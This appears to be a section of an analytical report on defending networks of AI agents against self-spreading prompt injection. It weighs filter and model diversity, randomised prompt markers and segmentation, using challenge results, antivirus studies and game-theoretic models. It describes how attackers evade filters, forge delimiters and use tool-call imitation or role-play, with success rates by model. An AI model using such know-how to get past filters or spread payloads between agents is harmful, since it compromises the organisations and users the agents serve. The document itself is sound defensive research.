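If each agent has several filters in a row, a payload gets through only if all of them miss it. Two filters that each miss 10% of payloads will together let through 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss exactly the same payloads. Real pairs usually fall in between, because some inputs are hard for almost any filter to catch, just as some inputs are hard for almost any programmer to handle correctly.

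Putting different filters on different agents limits how many agents a payload can reach by evading one filter. Most filters give the same result whenever they check the same text. If all agents share such a filter, a payload that gets past it once gets past it everywhere, so the filter makes outbreaks less frequent but not smaller.

Suppose payloads have an R of 2.4 when nothing blocks them, and each filter misses 10% of them independently of the others:

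| Arrangement | Payloads that can compromise some agents | Payloads with R above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter on every agent | 10% | 10% |
| Two filters, each on half the agents | 19% | 19% |
| Three filters, each on a third of the agents | 27% | 2.8% |
| Two filters in a row on every agent | 1% | 1% |
| Three filters in a row on every agent | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Splitting the agents between two filters lets more payloads spread than using one filter for everyone, because the attacker has two chances to find a gap and half the population is enough for an R of 1.2. With three filters, a payload that evades only one has an R of 0.8 and dies out, though it still compromises some agents. Using the filters in series lets far fewer payloads spread or compromise any agents, so the main reason to split the agents instead is that each one runs only one filter and has only that filter's false alarms.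 If all the filters missed the same payloads, every figure in the table would be 10%.

Filters can also check what an agent sends. Using the same filter in both directions adds little, because a compromised agent's filter has already missed the payload once. A different filter on outgoing messages could stop the payload from leaving.

### A public challenge against several defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge that produced the most detailed figures on combined defences for agents. Participants tried to write emails that would make a simulated assistant send a message its user had not asked for. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. They knew in general how the defences worked and learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded.

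The assistant ran on either GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3, an open model from Microsoft. Three of the defences were filters: a text classifier, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal state for a change of task after the model reads an email. The fourth, spotlighting, puts outside text between markers with a random ending, replaces the spaces in that text with a random string, and adds an instruction not to obey anything between the markers.

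Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase succeeded, but teams could keep trying. In one task, teams had to get the assistant to reveal a figure from another email. On GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that attempted this task eventually beat the classifier, 53% beat spotlighting, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat the judge. Only 17% beat all the defences used together.

The organisers then strengthened the defences for a second phase, in which nobody beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini. A leaderboard from that phase lists three teams that beat it on Phi-3, so the choice of model still mattered even with several filters in place.

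Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran the filters on the 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant use its email tool, including those a filter had caught. The classifier missed 39.6% of them, TaskTracker missed 23.9% when based on Phi-3 and 11.9% when based on the newer Phi-4, and the judge missed 0.6%. These rates and the published results for combinations make it possible to check for independence:

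| Filters in a row | Missed by all if independent | Actually missed by all |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Both versions of TaskTracker | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Classifier and both versions of TaskTracker | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| All of these and the judge | 0.007% | 0.2% |

The classifier and TaskTracker use different methods, and their misses were closer to independent than those of the two TaskTracker versions, which use the same method on different models. Someone buying a second filter may therefore gain more by choosing one that uses a different method than one that only changes the model.

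The attacks that fooled the judge were also unusually hard for the other three filters to catch. The judge missed about 150 attacks. If the other filters had caught these at their usual rate, about seven would have got past all four filters, but about 50 did.

No filter was best against both sets of attacks. From the first phase to the second, the judge's miss rate rose from 0.6% to 3.5%, while the rate for TaskTracker with Phi-4 fell from 11.9% to 0.2%. An organisation that kept only the judge because of the first results would have had the weaker filter against the second set. This is a good reason to run more than one kind of filter, even when one looks nearly perfect.

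### Antivirus products tested on the same malware

The closest thing to a long record of filter variety comes from antivirus software. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) used 1,599 malicious programs that decoy computers had collected in 2008. Every day for at least 30 days, they submitted each one to VirusTotal, a service that ran it through 32 antivirus products. Only one sample was caught by every product every time, and 21 products missed the hardest sample to detect at least once. The samples were less varied than 1,599 unrelated programs would be, because 1,054 of them were probably self-altering malware from just 81 families.

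In *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues removed the six worst products from the same data and counted a sample as caught if any product in a group flagged it. None of the remaining 26 products caught everything, but 25% of pairs and 52% of trios did. According to *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), a pair missed on average about a tenth as much as a single product, so a sample that evaded one product had roughly a 10% chance of evading another. If a payload with an R of 2.4 carried over between filters at that rate, three filters side by side would lower R to 0.96, which is barely enough to stop it from spreading.

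The hardest samples evaded detection much more often than this average. On one day, 14 of the 26 products missed the same sample. Among the ten best products, most samples were easy to catch, but a few still evaded at least half of those products on average.

Newer malware was even harder to detect. In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013) tested 42 products on 922 samples from August 2012 and analysed the best 35. Fewer than 12% of pairs and 24% of trios detected every sample, and as many as 31 of the 35 products missed the same one. If an organisation divided its agents equally among 35 filters and a payload evaded 31 of them, an R of 2.4 would fall only to 2.1.

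The products were not fully independent, partly because VirusTotal shares samples with antivirus companies. Sharing improves detection, but it also means the companies learn from the same examples. Developers of injection filters may also learn from the same examples as each other.

### Attackers who know the filters

These studies used malware that was circulating at the time. An input designed to beat a particular set of filters is a harder test, and researchers tried such inputs first with images and later with prompts.

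An adversarial image is a picture with changes, often too small to notice, that make a computer label it wrongly. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tests whether several weak defences against such images add up to a strong one. The researchers combined three detectors that others had designed separately, rejected an image if any detector flagged it, and gave the attacker full knowledge of all three. The average change needed to fool the system rose from 0.11 to 0.18 on their scale, but a change of that size was still imperceptible.

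Images designed to evade one detector often evaded the others too. The weakest of the three detectors missed 92% to 96% of the images designed to evade the other two, but those two missed only 18% to 21% of the images designed to evade the weakest. Similarly, prompt injections made for strong models work on weak models more often than the reverse.

He and colleagues also tested a defence that compares a model's labels for an image before and after simplifying the image in two ways. Its designers had reported 99.7% accuracy against attackers who did not know about the defence. He and colleagues, who did know about it, evaded it on every image they tried.

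Combining defences may still work. *ATHENA* (2020) reports that two or three weak image defences are seldom enough against every type of attack, but that the defences in a larger, more varied set can cover one another's gaps. The attacker in the study by He and colleagues also had more information than most people who write to an email assistant would.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten most published defences for language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A filter's score on a fixed set of old attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against someone who is trying to beat it.

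Controls that don't depend on recognising an attack may hold up better. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, combined four measures in a six-agent system: signing messages so recipients can check where they came from, cleaning text passed between agents, restricting each agent's tools, and looking for unusual traffic. Together these cut the injection success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against single defences, but Paul and Nandy give no comparable figure for all four together.

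### Giving each deployment its own format

Operating systems already use randomness to stop one exploit from working everywhere. Some exploits make a program jump to a particular address in memory. If the system loads the program at a different address each time, an exploit with a fixed address will usually crash the program instead of taking it over. *Similarity-based matching meets Malware Diversity* (2014) notes that this variety gives measurable protection against exploits that rely on a known layout. It also describes how malware authors can use the same technique to make every copy of their program look different to a scanner.

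Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, applied the idea to prompts. For each request, their software picks a random pair of markers from a list and places the untrusted text between them. The system prompt names the markers and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. The choice is random because an attacker who knew the markers could fake the end of the untrusted text and add an instruction that looked genuine.

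Suppose the list has n pairs, the attacker guesses one at random, and a correct guess always succeeds. If an attack with a wrong guess still succeeds with probability p, the overall chance of success is

1/n + p × (n − 1)/n = p + (1 − p)/n

This has the same form as the factor for a mixed population, t + (1 − t)/m. With p at 5%, 100 pairs give a success rate of 5.95%, and even a million pairs cannot bring it below 5%, because randomising the prompts removes only the advantage of knowing the format.

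Wang and colleagues tested the method with 1,200 attacks, each run five times. The success rate was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3. Attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33% of the time on Llama. They give no rates for the same attacks without the defence, so it is unclear how much the defence helped.

The wording of the system prompt made a large difference, as it did with the warning against self-spreading payloads. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, the researchers used the same list of markers and compared five ways of explaining them to the model. The success rate ranged from 21% to 95%.

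If a model reveals a marker from a fixed list, an attacker can use it in later attacks. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) therefore generated new markers for every request. On Llama 3.3, this lowered the success rate of one newer attack from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate fell from 45% to 38%, which could be due to chance.

The original defence had let through only 8% of the earlier attacks on the same Llama model, so the 88% is reason for caution about it. The improvement to 38% is hard to attribute to unpredictability, because no markers leaked in those runs and the attacker had none to reuse. The new markers may have been clearer to the model because they were long and labelled, the kind that Wang and colleagues had found most effective.

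Memory randomisation is a stronger defence than prompt randomisation because a program cannot jump to the right place using the wrong address, while a model can still obey an instruction inside the correct markers. An attacker who uses plain-language persuasion, for example by presenting the request as part of the user's work, doesn't need to imitate the prompt's format. Many successful emails in the LLMail-Inject challenge read like ordinary office messages.

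Changing the whole system prompt and task protects against such messages better than changing the markers alone could, but not well enough. Abdelnabi and colleagues took attacks written for the email assistant and tried them unchanged on a GPT-4o agent that had a different system prompt and analysed a data file. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 58% on a GPT-4o email assistant, a transfer ratio of about 0.64. If a self-spreading payload transferred equally well, an R of 2.4 would stay above 1.5 however many such variants an organisation used. However, both agents could send email, and an agent without that tool could not have carried out the attack.

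### False alarms and shared filters

Each filter added to a chain can also block harmless messages. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested their filters on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron. The classifier flagged none, the two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and the judge flagged 5.0%. Together the filters flagged 10%, which the researchers consider too many for real use without further adjustment. The separate rates add up to 14.7%, so some emails triggered more than one filter.

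The full set reduced missed attacks from 0.6% with the judge alone to 0.2% in the first phase, but doubled false alarms from 5% to 10%. This comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different alarm thresholds. For an assistant that reads thousands of ordinary emails for every attack, the extra false alarms could easily outweigh the few extra attacks caught. Even a single filter can be impractical if it is very sensitive. In Dorzhiev and Liu's comparison, the only filter that caught all 15 injections also flagged six of 20 harmless texts.

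Requiring several filters to agree reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. In the 2008 malware data, 52% of groups of three products caught everything when one alarm was enough, but only 5% did when two products had to agree. The loss in detection was smaller for the 2012 malware, where more than a third of the possible groups of 27 or 29 products caught everything by majority vote. Neither dataset included harmless files, so nobody could measure how many false alarms voting would have prevented.

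Buying filters from one vendor avoids some of this expense but creates another monoculture. If a company runs four different models behind the same filter, a payload that evades the filter reaches all four, and only the differences between the models can limit its spread. A faulty filter update would also affect every agent at once. Gashi and colleagues found that many antivirus products stopped detecting malware they had previously caught, probably because of changes to their detection rules. One product stopped detecting 586 of the 1,599 samples.

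## A mixed population or everyone on the most robust model

Instead of mixing models, an organisation could run every agent on the model that resists attacks best. Which approach is better depends on the payload, which the attacker picks after the organisation has chosen its models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes this as a game in which the defender first commits to a design that the attacker can study, and the attacker then chooses the most rewarding way to attack it.

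Mixing models is only a hedge against not knowing which payload will come. If the next payload were known, the best population would run entirely on the model that resists it best, because moving an agent to a model on which the payload works less often always lowers R.

### Crossed and nested weaknesses

Suppose each compromised agent exposes 2.5 others, and an organisation can choose between two models. The models' weaknesses are crossed if each model resists the payload that compromises the other. They are nested if any payload that compromises the stronger model also compromises the weaker one, but payloads made for the weaker model fail on the stronger.

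| Weaknesses | Payload | Success on model 1 | Success on model 2 | R, all on model 1 | R, all on model 2 | R, even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Crossed | B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| Nested | C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Nested | D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

In the crossed case, an attacker facing a uniform population sends the payload that works best against that population's model, and R is 1.5. An even mix lowers the worst-case R to 0.875, and any split between 40:60 and 60:40 keeps it below 1. Choosing one model for everyone by a secret coin toss would give the same average R, but half the time R would be 1.5 and an outbreak could compromise about 58% of agents.

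In the nested case, it is best to put everyone on the stronger model. The worst R is then 1.25, and moving any agent to the weaker model raises it. Since 1.25 is still above 1, the organisation would also need another defence, such as filters or limits on outgoing messages.

If everyone runs the most robust model, adding a second model lowers the worst R only if the payload that works best on the robust model works less often on the second. This means the transfer ratio from the robust model to the second must be below 1.

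### Which case the tests resemble

The lopsided transfer in the Gray Swan competition looks mostly nested, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the strong model. Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks on Opus succeeded most often when it operated a computer through screenshots and clicks (1.1%, compared with 0.6% when it used ordinary tools), but attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time on the same kind of task.

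The attacks on Opus worked at least half the time when rerun on Opus, but 44% of the time on the model that resisted them best. If the true rates were 50% and 44%, moving a third of the agents to that model would lower the worst R from 1.25 to 1.20. With only 44 attacks, though, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

*CounterSteer* (2026) has some evidence of crossed weaknesses. Using data from the LLMail-Inject email challenge, it calculates how often attacks that worked on one model also worked when participants resubmitted them against the other. The rate was 4.5% (4 of 88) when the defence was spotlighting and 38.9% (14 of 36) when it was a model acting as judge. Participants chose which attacks to resubmit, so this isn't a systematic test.

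The paper also describes replaying the challenge's attacks on two unrelated open models. Texts that imitate the format of a conversation or a tool call made up 90% to 97% of the successful attacks on each model, and many of the same texts worked on both. Models can therefore be weak to different attacks in most cases but share a weakness to one class, and an attacker who acts after the defender has chosen the models will pick from that class.

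### What could go wrong with the strong model

A flaw that only the strong model has could reverse the conclusion, and 44 attacks are too few to rule one out. If 1% of the attacks that break Opus relied on such a flaw, a sample of 44 would have a 64% chance of containing no such attack.

Suppose the nested example has a third payload, which works 90% of the time on the strong model and never on the weak one. With everyone on the strong model, the worst R is 2.25. Moving about 36% of agents to the weak model lowers the worst R to 1.43, but also raises R for payload C from 1.25 to 1.43. If the attacker uses the third payload when they have it and payload C otherwise, the mix lowers the average R only if the chance that they have the third payload is above about 18%.

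A bad software update can affect every agent at once, even without an attacker. Nagaraj and Lee treat such an update as a common shock, and adding more agents on the same model does not reduce its effect. Suppose each model has a 1% chance per year of an update that disables its agents. A uniform population then has a 1% chance of losing all its agents. An even mix of two models has about a 2% chance of losing half and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing all of them, if the updates fail independently. The expected loss is the same, so the mix is worthwhile only if half the agents could keep essential work going.

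The same arithmetic applies if a provider has an outage or withdraws a model. But an organisation could get much of this protection by keeping a second model tested and ready, without letting it read outside messages every day.

### Weak members as a way in

A mixed population gives an attacker a choice of targets. If agent i falls for an attempt with probability qᵢ, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one agent falls is

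1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃) …

Suppose ten agents each face one attack attempt, and attempts succeed at the competition's rates of 0.5% against Opus and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If all ten agents run on Opus, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 4.9%. Switching one agent to Gemini raises it to 12.5%, and switching five raises it to 37%.

The outcomes aren't independent if the attacker sends all ten agents the same text. If any text that works on a stronger model also works on the weaker ones, and each model always responds to a given text in the same way, the attacker's chance of compromising at least one agent equals the chance of compromising the weakest. That chance is 8.5% with even one Gemini agent, compared with 0.5% if all ten run on Opus.

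A compromised agent can then write to the others as a colleague. Nagaraj and Lee point out that this gives the attacker a way to persuade other agents as well as a technical route to them, so closing the technical links may not contain an outbreak. If an organisation mixes models, it makes sense to give the most robust one to the agents that read outside material.

Carter, Okhravi and Riordan (2014), in *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity*, found a similar trade-off in a system that moves a running program between operating systems. In one of their examples, the attacker can break three of five platforms, and the defender doesn't know which. An attacker who needs control for more than half the time is certain to succeed if the program rotates through all five, but has a 30% chance if it alternates between two chosen at random. If the attacker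 needs only a moment of control, the chance of success is 60% with one platform, 90% with two and 100% with five.

Carter and colleagues conclude that diversity helps against attacks that require lasting control but hurts against fast attacks that need to succeed only once. A self-spreading payload has to compromise many agents, but an attacker may need to compromise only one to steal a confidential file. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) likewise concludes that software diversity can raise security, lower it or make no difference, depending on the conditions.

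### How much harder variety makes the attack

An attacker may need a separate payload for each model. In the competition, participants needed about 200 attempts per success on Opus and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Finding one payload for each would take about 212 attempts, only 6% more than for Opus alone. Adding a second model as robust as Opus instead, with no transfer between the two, would double the total to about 400. The attempts add up rather than multiply, so even in the best case five models take only five times as many attempts as one.

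Participants succeeded against each model at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so they showed no sign of running out of ideas. Attackers who automate the search can also make many more attempts than a person could.

Variety may also make each model a less attractive target. Nagaraj and Lee analyze an attacker who chooses between a shared model, where the damage grows with the number of agents using it, and a single outside target. The attacker prefers the shared model once the number of agents on it exceeds a threshold, which rises with the difficulty of breaking the model and the risk of punishment. If that threshold were 100 agents, a population of 150 on one model would attract the attacker, but two groups of 75 on different models would not, unless one payload worked on both. The paper's parameters are illustrative, so it gives no threshold for real systems.

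A mix that brings R just below 1 leaves little margin. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that an attacker must increase transmission by a fraction (1 − R)/R to bring R back to 1. For the even mix in the crossed case, that increase is only 14%.

They consider segmentation, which divides agents into groups that cannot reach one another, more dependable than diversity alone. With an R of 1.5, an outbreak would reach about 58% of a connected population. With four isolated groups, an attack that entered one would reach at most 15% of the population. An attacker who entered all four would again reach 58%, and entering all four may not be hard if every group contains assistants that accept email from strangers.

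### Who pays for variety

Diversity has the same free-rider problem as vaccination. *Software diversity* (Neti, Somayaji and Locasto, 2012) models this with two computer owners who share a program that attackers have just broken. Each can keep the program or pay to switch to another. If switching costs 4 and sharing a program costs each owner 10, the total cost is lowest when exactly one owner switches, but each would prefer the other to do it.

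If they can't agree who moves, in equilibrium each stays with probability (10 + 4)/(2 × 10), or 70%. They end up on the same program 58% of the time, and their average combined cost is 14 instead of 4. Neti and colleagues conclude that having a choice of software isn't enough and that some coordination would help.

They also extend the game to many owners. Suppose 100 organisations all start on the same one of four equally good models, each organisation's risk rises by one unit for every organisation on its model, and switching costs 20 units. Organisations will leave until 40 remain on the original model and 20 are on each of the others. The combined cost of risk and switching would be lowest with only about 32 on the original model. Too few organisations leave because one that leaves also lowers the risk for those that stay, and nobody pays it for that.

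In this example the shortfall raises the combined cost by only about 2%, because whoever runs a rarer model gets much of the benefit. The shortfall could be larger for a payload that spreads between organisations. Nagaraj and Lee find that firms invest too little in prevention when a compromise can spread between them, and that the gap grows the further it would spread. Reid and colleagues analyse a single organisation that controls all its agents. Such an organisation has a better incentive to vary its models because it keeps the benefit.

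Companies may also add variety by choosing cheaper models that are easier to attack. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers, gives average prices per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) of $0.13 for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. The open models' share of US business usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year. Open models were generally easier to attack in the competition. If that is still true of newer ones, a company that adds one to save money may increase the risk for everyone its agents write to.

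### How many models agents run on

To measure variety when some types are much more common than others, Neti and colleagues use a family of measures from ecology, one of which is the effective number:

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of each type. Two equally common models have an effective number of 2, but a 90:10 split has only about 1.2. The 2011 market shares that Neti and colleagues cite, with Windows on 91% of desktop computers, also give 1.2.

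No source counts all agents by model, but several 2026 datasets provide partial data. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on language model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. These shares give an effective number of about 2.4 companies, down from about 3.5 a year earlier.

Spending is a poor guide to how many agents run on each model, because prices differ. Marshall (2026) reports a survey with a different ranking in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Of 162 enterprises that named a main platform for building agents, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. The effective number of platforms is between about 4 and 5.6, depending on how the remaining third divides. But these shares are for platforms, and a company's agents may run on several models.

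Usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, looks even more varied. Menlo Ventures reports that agents account for 80% of the tokens there. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) reports that the service handled 210 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 November. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 65 trillion of these, and another version handled 15.4 trillion. The effective number of models is between 8 and 9 if every version counts separately, and about 6 if the two DeepSeek versions count as one. These figures leave out usage that customers buy directly from model companies or run on their own machines.

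Two versions of one model probably share many weaknesses, so counting them separately overstates the protection. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to any two models between which payloads transfer. Suppose an attacker is as likely to target a model as that model is common, and the payload works on every other model with transfer ratio t. If N is the effective number without transfer, the corrected number is

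1 / (t + (1 − t)/N)

With N at 2.4 and t at 0.3, this gives about 1.7. If the attacker always targets the most common model, which has a 55% share, the result is only about 1.8 even with no transfer.

Different products may also run on the same model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agent products and finds that most depend mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Only the companies behind those models and Chinese developers run their own. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose between providers, so a company that buys one of the others may not be able to diversify.

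### Deliberate variety or one well-defended model

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends varying the models, training approaches, prompts and reasoning methods, and adding human reviewers and rule-based checks, again because agents that share a weakness can agree on a wrong answer. The institute accepts that this may make individual agents less consistent or efficient.

This argument is strongest for agents that check one another. A checker adds nothing if it fails on every input that defeats the agent it checks, so even a less robust model can be a useful checker if it fails on different inputs. A checker that can only block actions, and cannot send messages or open files, also adds less risk than an ordinary member of the population. A second model is harder to justify for agents that do the same job side by side, because an attacker can get in through any of them.

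The case for standardising on the most robust model is that an organisation can concentrate its testing on one system and avoid using less robust ones. A warning in the system prompt, a filter setting or a limit on tools may work on one model and fail on another, so each additional model needs its own tests.

Standardising helps only if the organisation chooses the model for its resistance to attack, and general ability is a poor guide to that. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on a difficult science test and found a weak correlation (−0.31), which could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. According to Menlo Ventures, business spending currently follows capability, so the market could settle on a single model that is not the hardest to attack.
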